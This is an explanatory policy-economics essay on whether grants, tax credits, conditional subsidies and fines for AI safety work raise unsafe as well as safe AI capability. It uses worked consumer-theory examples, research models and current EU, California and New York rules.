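# Do subsidies to AI safety work raise unsafe capability as well as safe capability?

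## What are safe and unsafe capability, and what can funding or a penalty change?

AI safety work is research, testing and engineering that aims to reduce the chance or size of harm from AI. AI developers pay for some of it themselves. Foundations and governments can fund more, and governments can also fine companies for releasing systems that fail a safety standard. But a developer that receives money for safety work may end up with more to spend on everything it makes, including unsafe systems.

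*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory with one staff and one pool of computing power ("compute"). In the paper's reference split, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers, all on the same chips. If the pool is 100 units and a foundation pays for 3 more on condition that they go to safety research, the laboratory could raise safety research from 5 units to 8. It could also keep safety research at 5, charge 3 of those units to the foundation, and move 3 of its own units into training stronger models. Either way, it can truthfully show the foundation 3 units of safety research. Economists call money fungible to the extent that it frees the recipient's own money this way.

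Real laboratories look a good deal like this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its compute in a stock-market filing as "a single, fungible pool", as Gan notes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, and that it does not disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic does not disclose its spending on safety research either, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, though it has said that safety took 6 percent of its research and development compute in a sample week in July. If that week was typical, and if cost is proportional to compute, safety research used roughly $350 million of compute in half a year. A $50 million grant would be well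 below what the company spends on safety anyway.

A laboratory cannot always turn money into chips at once. Anthropic says that customer demand exceeds the compute it has. A grant to such a laboratory frees cash before it frees compute, and the laboratory can spend that cash on salaries or next year's chips. Any extra compute for safety this year has to come from capability research or from what customers get.

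### The two capabilities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "general capabilities" for things like a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning and its ability to make a series of decisions. Safe capability is what a developer's AI can do in forms that meet a stated safety standard, and unsafe capability is what it can do in forms that don't.

The same trained model can supply both safe and unsafe capability. A coding model may meet the standard if it has passed tests for sabotage and works in a sealed environment under a monitor, but may fail it if given open internet access and no monitor. The standard also has to be stated, because tightening it reclassifies some capability as unsafe even if no model has changed. Definitions of safety differ considerably. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats safety as an attribute that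 developers pay to improve, with a minimum level set by the regulator. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* lists several definitions, including the probability that a developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that its developers did not intend.

Safety work is an input to safe capability, not safe capability itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika sort safety research into robustness (withstanding attackers and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (making the systems themselves less hazardous) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the wider setting, such as malicious use). The line between safety research and capability research is blurry. Training a language model on what users prefer in summaries or code can count as safety work, but users prefer smarter models, so the training also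 makes the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such side effects "capabilities externalities". They are a second way that safety funding can raise capability, and they don't require anyone to shift money between budgets.

### Two ways to model a developer

The simplest model treats the developer as a shopper. It has a budget M and buys an amount S of safe capability and an amount U of unsafe capability, at prices p and q:

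pS + qU = M

Safe capability normally costs more per unit because its price includes testing and restrictions. In this model, unsafe capability is a quantity that can rise or fall, so we can ask whether a subsidy raises it. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily the developer swaps one kind for the other when their relative price changes. The model suits a company with many products or releases, only some of which meet the standard.

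Most formal work on AI races has a different build, with one level of capability that safety effort makes less risky. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each developer buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

"Safety" here means the odds that the developer causes no disaster. The constants A and B set how productive compute is, while α and β describe how fast safety and performance grow with the compute used for each. The last exponent, θ, sets how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. θ can be low, or even negative, where customers will only buy a product that is both safe and good. Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

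Suppose a richer developer doubles both kinds of compute. This multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose also that α and β are both one half and the odds of safety start at 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance. If θ is 0.5, the chance of safety rises to about 91.5 percent. If θ is 2, it falls to about 86 percent, even though the developer has doubled its safety compute.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a similar model, in which firms split scarce resources between speed and safety. Gan's laboratory also faces this trade-off, but divides its compute among speed, safety and serving customers.

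Neither model is obviously right. The shopper model cleanly separates the effects of money from the effects of prices, but it assumes that a developer buys safe and unsafe capability separately. In practice, a single training run may produce a system that the developer can deploy in either form, so cheaper training would lower both prices together. The model with one capability is closer to how a frontier laboratory works, but it doesn't treat unsafe capability as a separate quantity, so we can only ask whether risk rises. A result that holds in both models deserves more trust than a result that depends on one of them.

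Both also assume a developer that weighs safety against cost consistently. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks this holds for a reasonable developer under time pressure and for some negotiations between a company and its staff. It holds much less well when a company adopts safety measures to satisfy regulators, outside assessors or the public. Such a company buys the cheapest measures that satisfy those people, so a subsidy for safety work might mostly reduce the cost of looking safe.

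### Four instruments and two effects

An earmarked grant is a fixed sum that the developer may spend only on safety work. A price subsidy, such as a tax credit or a matching grant, pays a share of the developer's safety spending. A conditional subsidy pays out only if the developer meets a safety standard. A penalty on unsafe deployment is a tax, fine or liability for deploying a system that fails the standard.

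These instruments act on a developer through two channels, which are easiest to see in a household's shopping. Imagine a family that spends £100 a week on food, £20 of it on fruit and £10 on biscuits. Someone gives the family a £10 voucher for fruit. Since it was going to buy more than £10 of fruit anyway, it can hand over the voucher, keep £10 of its own cash, and buy a little more of several things, perhaps including biscuits. No price has moved. The change in what it buys comes only from having more to spend, and economists call that an income effect. (Had the family been spending just £4 a week on fruit, the voucher would have pushed it into buying more fruit than it would choose with cash.)

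Now suppose the shop halves the price of fruit instead. Fruit is now cheaper relative to biscuits, which encourages the family to buy more fruit and fewer biscuits. But its usual fruit costs £10 instead of £20, so the family is also £10 better off and may spend some of that on biscuits. If someone took the £10 away, the family could just afford its old basket at the new prices. Any change it then made to that basket would be the substitution effect, which is the response to relative prices with purchasing power held fixed. Whether the family buys more or fewer biscuits overall depends on whether the substitution effect is larger than the effect of being £10 better off.

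A tax on biscuits also works through both channels. Biscuits become more expensive relative to fruit, and a family that keeps buying them has less money left.

If fruit stands for safe capability and biscuits for unsafe capability, the four instruments line up as follows.

| Instrument | Developer's overall resources | Relative cost of the unsafe option |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarked grant | Rise | No change, if the developer already spends more than the grant on safety work |
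| Price subsidy | Rise | Rises, because the safety work in safe capability gets cheaper |
| Conditional subsidy | Rise, if the developer meets the standard | Rises by the payment that an unsafe developer forgoes |
| Penalty on unsafe deployment | Fall, if the developer deploys an unsafe system anyway | Rises by the expected penalty |

A conditional subsidy and a penalty of the same size give a developer the same financial incentive to be safe. Forgoing a $10 million payment costs it as much as paying a $10 million fine. But a developer that complies to earn the payment ends up with $10 million more than one that complies to avoid the fine, and it can spend that money on its next system.

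*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to its AI system to several competing firms. Both the company and its customers can pay for extra safety training, which makes accidents rarer. In this model, higher fines for accidents increase safety investment and lower profits. Subsidies for safety training also increase investment, but they raise profits at public expense. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes perfect enforcement, and focuses on errors such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. The opposite effects on profits don't seem to depend on those limits, because fines take money from companies and subsidies give it to them.

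In the same model, a payment can transfer money without changing a price. When firms pay for the AI by the token (the small chunk of text that a language model processes), the fee raises the cost of every extra sale and they produce less. When they pay running costs plus a flat subscription, the subscription does not change how much they produce. An earmarked grant that a developer fully absorbs resembles the subscription, except that the developer receives the money instead of paying it.

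An income effect need not be bad for safety. Redwood Research describes one without using the term. It argues that if a reasonable developer gets diminishing returns from extra capability, making that developer more powerful in any way will lead it to spend more on safety. A richer laboratory may buy more of both, as the family did.

### Harm by amount and harm by share

Whether an increase in both safe and unsafe capability raises harm depends on whether harm arises from the amount of unsafe capability or from its share of the total. Suppose a developer has 80 units of safe capability and 20 of unsafe capability, and a grant leads it to expand each by a tenth, to 88 and 22. The amount of unsafe capability rises by 2 units, but its share is still one fifth.

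If every unsafe deployment carries its own chance of disaster, harm depends on the amount of unsafe capability, and the 8 extra safe units don't offset the 2 extra unsafe ones. If safe systems protect people from unsafe ones, by catching their attacks or drawing away their users, harm may instead depend on the unsafe share of total capability. In that case, growth that raises both in the same proportion leaves harm unchanged.

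Hendrycks and Mazeika use both measures. They want safety researchers to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio", which is close to a share, and to demonstrate a fall in total risk. They advise more cautious researchers to avoid adding to general capabilities at all. In their example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at flagging unfamiliar inputs. A method that only raises accuracy will therefore improve the safety score without making the model any safer than it would have been by default.

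*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two competing firms, measures harm differently. It makes the risk of disaster depend on how far the most advanced system's capability exceeds a safety threshold. If capability is 120, the threshold is 100, and both grow by 10%, the ratio between them stays the same but the gap widens from 20 to 22, so risk can rise. If both grow by 10 units instead, the gap stays at 20. "Equal growth" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies percentages or units.

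For catastrophes, the amount or the gap looks like a better measure than the share. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that an existential catastrophe is permanent, so the world cannot tolerate even one, and having many safe systems helps little unless they defend against the unsafe ones. Gan's model also gives some support for using the amount, because danger in the model builds up with each unit of capability gained and each month spent at a dangerous level, while accumulated safety knowledge scales down all later danger. The share makes more sense for everyday faults, where a person uses AI a fairly fixed number of times and wants to know how often it will go wrong.

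### The funding claim and the penalty claim

The funding claim is that money for safety work expands unsafe capability along with safe capability. This can happen through the budget only if the recipient can free some of its own money and wants more unsafe capability when it is richer. Neither is certain. A developer might resort to unsafe releases only when short of cash, much as some households buy less instant coffee when their income rises. A price subsidy also has a substitution effect away from unsafe capability, so the net result depends on the sizes of the income and substitution effects. Risk compensation, in which better safety methods lead a developer to take more risk, is a separate mechanism and needs no extra money. Even where the funding claim is true, it is bad news only if harm rises with the amount of unsafe capability or with the gap between unsafe and safe capability.

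A penalty on unsafe deployment makes the unsafe option more expensive relative to the safe one almost by definition, provided that the authorities detect violations and collect the fines. The second part of the penalty claim, that the penalty has no other effect, is harder to defend, because a developer that deploys the unsafe system and pays the fine has less to spend on everything, including safety work.

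## When does money for safety work raise unsafe capability?

Standard consumer theory implies that the effect of safety money on an AI developer with a fixed budget depends on the form of the money. An earmarked grant raises unsafe capability whenever the developer can offset it by cutting its own safety spending and wants more unsafe capability as it gets richer. A price subsidy is less likely to do so, because it also makes safe capability cheaper relative to unsafe capability. In the simplest version of the model, the subsidy raises unsafe capability exactly when the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1.

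### Halving the price of safe capability

The developer spends its whole budget M on safe capability S, at price p, and unsafe capability U, at price q. Suppose the value it gets from a mix of the two is

V = [w^(1/σ) × S^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w)^(1/σ) × U^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where w is the weight it puts on safe capability and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If unsafe capability becomes 1 percent dearer relative to safe capability, the developer cuts the ratio of unsafe to safe by about σ percent, whatever mix it started with. (At σ = 1 the formula breaks down, and V becomes S^w × U^(1−w).) The developer gets the most value from its budget by buying

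S = M × w × p^(−σ) ÷ D

U = M × (1−w) × q^(−σ) ÷ D

where D = w × p^(1−σ) + (1−w) × q^(1−σ).

The price of safe capability, p, affects unsafe capability, U, only through D. A lower p reduces D and raises U if σ is below 1, and does the opposite if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, D doesn't depend on p, so U doesn't change.

For example, a developer with a budget of 100 gives equal weight to safe and unsafe capability, which each cost 1 per unit, so it buys 50 units of each. A government then offers to pay half the price of every unit of safe capability, which lowers the developer's price for it to 0.5.

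| Elasticity of substitution | Safe capability | Developer's own bill for it | Unsafe capability | Unsafe share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the subsidy | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 41.4 | 58.6 | 41% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 133.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 20% |

This pattern arises because the developer has a fixed budget, and whatever it doesn't spend on safe capability goes to unsafe capability. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price of safe capability leads the developer to buy only 66 percent more of it. Its own spending on safe capability therefore falls from 50 to 41.4, and the other 58.6 goes to unsafe capability. At an elasticity of 2, the developer buys so much more safe capability that its spending on it rises, and it has to cut back on unsafe capability.

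In this example, the subsidy can raise unsafe capability by at most a third. This happens when the developer insists on equal amounts of safe and unsafe capability (an elasticity of zero) and ends up with 66.7 of each. At any elasticity above zero, the subsidy lowers the unsafe share of capability. At an elasticity of 0.5, it therefore reduces harm if harm depends on that share, but increases harm if harm depends on the amount of unsafe capability.

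A real subsidy would probably lower the price of safe capability much less. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for AI safety research, which is only part of the cost of safe capability. Suppose safety work accounts for a fifth of the price and a credit pays half of that. The price of safe capability then falls by 10 percent. Unsafe capability still rises at an elasticity of 0.5, from 50 to 51.3, and still falls at an elasticity of 2, from 50 to 47.4, but both changes are small.

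### Which side of 1?

It's hard to say what the elasticity is for a real developer. If a company's coding assistant does nearly the same job for customers with monitoring as without it, the company will switch readily to the monitored version when that version gets cheaper. A laboratory that uses an unrestricted internal model to build and test its safe products needs both, so its elasticity will be low. The same company could have a high elasticity for its products and a low one for its research.

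Tsoy's model contains a hint that points towards the low side, although the firms in it have no unsafe capability to buy. A subsidy in that model lowers the unit cost of collecting data for safety training. Setting aside any safety training that its AI supplier provides, a firm wants an amount of data proportional to

(1 ÷ unit cost)^(1/(1+r))

where r is a positive number that describes how fast accidents become rarer as the data grows. If doubling the data halves the accidents, r is 1. Halving the unit cost then leads the firm to want 41 percent more data, and its bill for safety falls by 29 percent. For any positive r, the firm less than doubles its data when the cost halves, so the subsidy always leaves it with money to spare.

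In Tsoy's model that money becomes profit. A developer with a fixed budget and an unsafe option would instead spend it on unsafe capability, as the developer in the table does when the elasticity is below 1. The model's result is weak evidence about frontier laboratories because it follows from an assumed curve relating data to everyday accidents.

### Splitting the result into two effects

At an elasticity of 1, the subsidy leaves unsafe capability unchanged at 50 because the income and substitution effects cancel out. The economist Eugen Slutsky's method separates the two effects in the same way as for the family's half-price fruit.

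The developer's old purchases, 50 units of each, now cost 25 + 50 = 75. So take 25 away from the developer's budget of 100. With 75 to spend, it puts half into each kind of capability, which buys 75 units of safe capability at the subsidised price and 37.5 units of unsafe capability. The substitution effect has lowered unsafe capability by 12.5. Now give the 25 back. The developer again splits the money in half, and the 12.5 that goes to unsafe capability takes it back up to 50. That is the income effect. (Some textbooks hold the developer's satisfaction fixed instead of its old purchases, which makes both effects 14.6. They still cancel.)

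At an elasticity of 0.5, the same steps lower unsafe capability to 43.9 and then raise it to 58.6. At an elasticity of 2, they lower it to 25 and then raise it to 33.3.

The cut-off of 1 depends on an assumption in the formula for V, which is that a developer with 10 percent more money buys 10 percent more of everything. Let η be the percentage rise in unsafe capability when the developer's budget rises by 1 percent. If a small subsidy lowers the price of safe capability by 1 percent, unsafe capability changes by

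(share of budget spent on safe capability) × (η − σ) percent.

In general, a small subsidy raises unsafe capability when σ is below η. If developers spend a larger share of their budget on unsafe capability as they get richer, with an η of 1.5, then a subsidy can raise it even when σ is 1.2. If η is 0.4, σ has to be below 0.4.

### A grant instead of a subsidy

Suppose the government gives the developer an earmarked grant of 50, with both prices back at 1. The developer now has 150 and buys 75 units of each kind of capability. It spends the grant and 25 of its own money on safe capability, and its remaining 75 on unsafe capability. The funder can check that all 50 went to safe capability, but unsafe capability has still risen by half. Because the grant doesn't change prices, the result is the same at every elasticity.

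At an elasticity of 1, the half-price subsidy costs the government 50, the same as the grant, but results in 25 more units of safe capability and 25 fewer units of unsafe capability. Under the grant, the developer pays full price for the last unit of safe capability it buys, so it has no reason to favour safe capability. The developer prefers the grant because its value V is 75 with the grant and about 70.7 with the subsidy, so we should expect developers to ask for grants.

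The details of a price subsidy can also make it more or less like a grant. Suppose the government pays half the price, up to a total of 25. The developer reaches that cap at 50 units, which it would have bought anyway. Every unit after that costs full price, so the subsidy works like a grant of 25, and the developer buys 62.5 of each.

Alternatively, the government could pay half the price of only the safe units beyond the 50 that the developer already buys. The developer gets nothing for those 50, so the subsidy has a substitution effect but no income effect. The developer then buys 75 safe and 37.5 unsafe units, as in Slutsky's calculation.

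| Instrument (elasticity of 1) | Cost to government | Safe capability | Unsafe capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Half price on every safe unit | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Earmarked grant of 50 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Half price, capped at 25 in total | 25 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Half price on safe units above 50 | 12.5 | 75 | 37.5 |

Paying only for increases in safety spending works much better here than the alternatives. It lowers unsafe capability at any elasticity above zero and costs the government a quarter as much as the full subsidy. However, a developer that expects such a scheme can lower its baseline by cutting safety spending beforehand, so that more of its later spending counts as an increase. If the government updates the baseline each year, buying more safe capability this year also reduces the developer's subsidy next year.

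Eyal-Cohen and Arbel see it as an advantage that a tax credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. In the fixed-budget model, this also causes the problem, because the credit makes the developer richer and nothing stops it from spending the gain on capability. Their proposal would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and use the money to fund public safety work. This would limit the income effect for the developers of most concern, if the tax authority can identify them.

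### More capability is not always more risk

The formulas that Jensen and colleagues use for a developer with a single level of capability can show whether the ranking of grants and subsidies still holds. Suppose the developer starts with 50 units of compute for safety, 50 for performance, and a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. Suppose also that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them.

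At an elasticity of 1, halving the price of safety compute doubles the amount used and does not change performance. This raises the chance of avoiding disaster to about 92.7 percent. A grant of 50 increases compute for both safety and performance by half. If performance makes safety much harder to achieve (θ = 2), the grant lowers the chance to 88 percent. If performance makes safety only a little harder (θ = 0.5), the grant raises the chance slightly, to 90.9 percent. The subsidy does better than the grant in both cases.

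At an elasticity of 0.5, the subsidy increases performance compute by 17 percent, as the fixed-budget model predicts. But it increases safety compute by 66 percent, and even with θ at 2 the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 90.8 percent. The subsidy makes a disaster more likely only if θ exceeds about 3.2. So a safety subsidy can raise capability and still reduce risk. Jensen and colleagues study a different subsidy, which lowers the price of compute for any use.

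### When earmarking binds

An earmark binds when it makes the developer buy more safe capability than it would have bought with an unrestricted grant of the same size. In the running example, a developer with a grant of G has 100 + G to spend and wants to spend half of it on safe capability. The earmark binds only if G is larger than (100 + G) ÷ 2, that is, if G is above 100.

This is twice what the developer was spending on safe capability before the grant. With a grant of 80, the developer wants 90 units of each kind. It spends the whole grant and 10 of its own money on safe capability, so the earmark makes no difference even though the grant is larger than its old spending of 50. With a grant of 140, it would like 120 units of each but has to buy 140 units of safe capability, so it spends all of its own 100 on unsafe capability.

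A binding earmark caps the increase in unsafe capability but doesn't undo the rise from 50 to 100. The developer can free up at most the money it was already spending on the earmarked item, and every pound of the grant beyond that amount goes where the funder intended.

The ceiling matters more when the item is a small part of the budget, as safety research is for AI laboratories. Suppose Gan's reference laboratory keeps splitting its compute 50-5-45 between capability research, safety research and customers when it gets richer. If a foundation pays for 3 more units of safety research, the laboratory ends up with a split of 51.5, 5.15 and 46.35 units. Half of the grant has gone to capability research and only a twentieth to safety research.

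If the foundation pays for 10 units of safety research, the earmark binds, because the laboratory would choose only 5.5 units if it could spend the grant freely. Safety research doubles from 5 units to 10, and the laboratory moves its own 5 units to other work, so half the grant adds to safety research. With a grant of 50 units, nine tenths would. Small grants to a laboratory with a large safety programme therefore free the largest share of their value for other work. For the earmark to bind at Anthropic, a grant would probably have to exceed the company's own spending on safety compute, perhaps $350 million in half a year.

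The leak from a small grant may not matter much, though. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, and that full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. If the 3-unit grant grew in line with the laboratory's compute, the extra 1.5 units of capability research would shorten that period by about five days. Some of the extra capability would also go into safe products.

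These calculations assume that the developer can redirect all of its own safety spending and that its budget is fixed. But staff commitments and internal politics may limit how much it can redirect, and a firm that can borrow or sell shares doesn't have a fixed budget.

### What would reverse the result?

If a developer resorts to unsafe releases only when short of cash, unsafe capability is an inferior good. Then η is negative, and both grants and price subsidies lower unsafe capability. This behavior seems more plausible for a struggling company than for a frontier laboratory that wants to train the strongest model it can.

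In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward. Speed is the model's nearest equivalent to unsafe capability, though the two aren't the same. Extra resources can still reduce risk. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that when there are few firms, each may spend some of the extra money on safety as well as capability.

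A stricter earmark could also work. The funder could require the developer to keep up its own spending on safe capability as well as spend the grant on it. In the running example, the developer would spend its own 50 and the grant of 50 on safe capability, and unsafe capability would stay at 50.

The funder then has to know what the developer would have spent without the grant, and last year's figure is a poor guide in a fast-growing industry. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. A rule that kept safety spending at its 2025 dollar level would have let the company cut safety's share of compute by almost three quarters. A rule based on the share would be stricter, but to check compliance, outsiders would need figures that Anthropic doesn't publish.

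The simplest option may be to fund someone other than the developer. A university or non-profit group that receives a safety grant can't spend it on training a frontier model, and the developer's budget doesn't change. But if the group does 10 units' worth of testing that the developer would have paid for, the developer saves 10 and can buy 55 units of each kind of capability.

In Tsoy's model, when the AI supplier does more safety training, each customer cuts its own by an equally useful amount, so total safety training doesn't rise until the customers have stopped doing any.

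Outside research can also make safe capability cheaper for the developer. If a university publishes a free method that halves the cost of safe capability, the developer faces the same prices as under the half-price subsidy. At an elasticity of 0.5, it will again buy 58.6 units of unsafe capability, even though it hasn't received any money. Paying outsiders leaves the developer's choice unchanged only if their work doesn't replace something the developer was buying and doesn't make safe capability cheaper. Research on protecting hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks would usually meet both conditions, but research on cheaper ways to align a company's own models would fail the second.

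## Do penalties on unsafe deployment change only relative cost?

A penalty on unsafe deployment changes only relative cost if the developer gets the money back in a way that doesn't depend on what it deploys. Otherwise, a developer that keeps deploying unsafe systems also has less to spend, which lowers its unsafe capability further and can lower its safe capability too. Actual fines in the EU, California and New York differ even more from the textbook penalty, because they don't rise automatically with each unit of unsafe capability.

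### Doubling the price of unsafe capability

The developer in the running example has a budget of 100 and buys 50 units each of safe and unsafe capability, at a price of 1 each. Suppose the government charges the developer 1 for every unit of unsafe capability, which doubles the price to 2. Assume for now that the developer deploys everything it buys and the government catches every violation.

| Elasticity of substitution | Safe, if government keeps the penalty | Unsafe, if government keeps the penalty | Safe, if government returns it | Unsafe, if government returns it |
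|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the penalty | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 29.3 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 80 | 20 |

When the government keeps the penalty revenue, unsafe capability falls at every elasticity, but safe capability may rise or fall. At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer switches little, so its spending on unsafe capability, including penalties, rises from 50 to 58.6, leaving only 41.4 for safe capability. At an elasticity of 2, it switches much more, so spending on unsafe capability falls to 33.3 and spending on safe capability rises to 66.7.

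Each quantity under the kept penalty is exactly half the quantity under the half-price subsidy for safe capability. The subsidy sets the prices of safe and unsafe capability at 0.5 and 1, and the penalty sets them at 1 and 2. Unsafe capability costs twice as much as safe capability in both cases, so the developer chooses the same mix. The two instruments differ only by an income effect, because the developer can afford twice as much of that mix under the subsidy.

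Slutsky's method separates this income effect from the substitution effect. At an elasticity of 1, the developer's old purchases now cost 150. If it received the missing 50, it would buy 75 units of safe capability and 37.5 of unsafe capability. Taking the 50 away lowers these to 50 and 25. The substitution and income effects of a penalty both reduce unsafe capability, whereas those of a subsidy work in opposite directions. In this example, the penalty's two effects on safe capability cancel out.

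### Giving the money back

In the last two columns of the table, the developer receives a lump sum equal to the penalties it pays, but treats that sum as fixed when deciding what to buy. At an elasticity of 1, it has 133.3 to spend. Half of this buys 66.7 units of safe capability, and the other half buys 33.3 units of unsafe capability and pays the 33.3 penalty on them.

This is the only version in which the penalty purely changes relative cost, because no money leaves the developer. (It is still slightly worse off, since its old purchases would cost 150. Under Slutsky's strict definition a small income effect therefore remains, and it shrinks towards nothing as the penalty gets smaller.)

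The lump sum must not depend on the developer's own penalties. If the government refunded each developer's penalties, an extra unit of unsafe capability would again cost 1 and the developer would return to 50 of each. A government could instead pool the penalties from many developers and pay each an equal share, so that one developer's choices barely affect the payment it receives.

Returning the money to the developer isn't obviously better than keeping it. The developer ends up with more safe capability but also more unsafe capability, 33.3 units instead of 25. If harm depends on the amount of unsafe capability, the income effect of keeping the penalty helps by reducing that amount. If safe systems protect people from unsafe ones, losing safe capability is harmful, and returning the money looks more attractive. The government could also spend the revenue on making safe capability cheaper.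 At an elasticity of 1, a penalty of 1 per unsafe unit raises 25, enough to pay a third of the price of safe capability. The developer then buys 75 safe units and 25 unsafe ones.

The formulas of Jensen and colleagues for a single level of capability give a similar result. The nearest equivalent of the penalty in these formulas is a doubling of the price of compute for performance. At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer cuts safety compute from 50 to 41.4, but it also cuts performance compute to 29.3. If performance makes safety much harder to achieve (θ = 2), the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90 to 93.3 percent. At a θ of 0.5, it rises only to 90.4 percent. Below a θ of about 0.35, the penalty makes a disaster more likely, because the cut in safety compute raises the risk more than the cut in performance lowers it.

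### Can subsidies expand the unsafe side and penalties the safe side?

In the running example, when the elasticity is below 1, subsidising safe capability raises unsafe capability, and penalising unsafe capability lowers safe capability. Above 1, both results reverse. The example therefore never produces the stronger asymmetry that people who favour penalties over subsidies sometimes have in mind, in which the subsidy raises unsafe capability and the penalty raises safe capability.

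To see when the asymmetry can occur, let h be the change in unsafe capability when the price of safe capability rises by one unit and the developer receives just enough money to stay as well off as before. This is the compensated cross-price effect. For a consistent buyer, h also measures how safe capability responds to the price of unsafe capability, again with compensation. Without compensation, the developer also loses money in proportion to how much it was buying:

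change in U per unit rise in p = h − S × (rise in U per extra unit of budget)

change in S per unit rise in q = h − U × (rise in S per extra unit of budget)

Let η_U and η_S be the percentage rises in unsafe and safe capability when the budget rises by 1 percent. The last term in both lines then has the form η × S × U ÷ M, with η_U in the first line and η_S in the second. A subsidy lowers p, so it raises U when the first line is negative. A penalty raises q, so it raises S when the second line is positive. Both happen only if

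η_S < h × M ÷ (S × U) < η_U

With only two things to buy, the middle term is the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the running example η_S and η_U are both 1, so no value of σ fits between them. Because the developer spends its whole budget, the average of η_S and η_U, weighted by budget shares, must be 1. For σ to fit between them, unsafe capability therefore has to be what economists call a luxury, meaning that its share of the budget grows as the developer gets richer.

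For example, suppose such a developer's customers insist on at least 40 units of safe capability. The developer initially divides the rest of its budget of 100 equally between safe and unsafe capability, with an elasticity of 1.5 between further safe units and unsafe ones. It therefore starts with 70 units of safe capability and 30 of unsafe capability. Halving the price of safe capability raises unsafe capability to 33.1. Doubling the price of unsafe capability instead raises safe capability to 75.1 and cuts unsafe capability to 12.4. At the starting point, η_S is 0.71, σ is 1.07 and η_U is 1.67. These values satisfy the condition.

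It is uncertain whether real developers fit this description. A company would fit if it did the minimum its customers demand and put its spare money into the strongest models it can train. Redwood Research's reasonable developer might not fit, because it spends more on safety as it becomes more powerful. If safe capability is the luxury instead, a subsidy can lower unsafe capability and a penalty can lower safe capability.

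### Fixed fines

Many penalties are fixed fines for breaking a rule. Once a developer has decided to pay one, the next unit of unsafe capability costs no more than before. Tsoy compares flat subscriptions and per-token fees to lump-sum and marginal taxes, and the same distinction applies to fixed fines and per-unit penalties.

Suppose the developer's value is the square root of S × U, which is the running example at an elasticity of 1, and it is fined for having more than 20 units of unsafe capability. If it complies, it buys 80 safe units and 20 unsafe units, for a value of √1600 = 40. If it pays a fine of F, it splits the remaining 100 − F equally between safe and unsafe capability, for a value of (100 − F) ÷ 2. Paying the fine is better whenever F is below 20.

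A fine of 10 therefore doesn't enforce the limit. The developer pays it and buys 45 units of each kind. The fine has only an income effect: safe and unsafe capability fall by the same amount, and the unsafe share is still one half. With a fine of 20 or more, the developer complies and pays nothing, but moves 30 units of spending from unsafe to safe capability. A small increase that brings the fine to 20 can therefore change its effect completely, while raising it from 21 to 200 has no further effect.

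The fine has to be larger when the developer can switch less readily. At an elasticity of 2, a fine of 10 is enough to enforce the same limit, but at an elasticity of 0.5 the fine has to be 36.

The fine needed to secure compliance also depends on the developer's budget. A developer with a budget of 200 would comply with the 20-unit limit only if the fine were at least 80, four times the fine needed at half that budget. Safety funding can therefore make a previously sufficient fine too small. Suppose the fine is 25, which is enough to hold the original developer to 20 unsafe units, and the developer then receives a grant of 50 earmarked for safe capability. It now does better by paying the fine and splitting the remaining 125 equally between safe and unsafe capability, which raises its unsafe capability from 20 units to 62.5.

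### What the laws charge for

Three laws come closest to penalizing unsafe frontier AI, and their terms appear in the European Commission's *Article 101*, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*.

| Law | What a developer can pay for | Largest penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentionally or negligently breaking the rules for general-purpose AI models, withholding information, or refusing corrective measures or access for an evaluation | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
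| California SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, or breaking its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same kinds of failure | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | From 1 January 2027 |

None of these penalties rises automatically with the amount of unsafe capability. The European Commission has to consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of an infringement, and California and New York set the sum by severity, so a worse violation may cost more. But the EU's upper limit depends on total turnover, so selling more safe products can raise the largest fine a company could face.

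A limit based on turnover at least grows with the developer, but it lags. If a company's turnover triples in a year, 3 percent of last year's turnover is only 1 percent of this year's.

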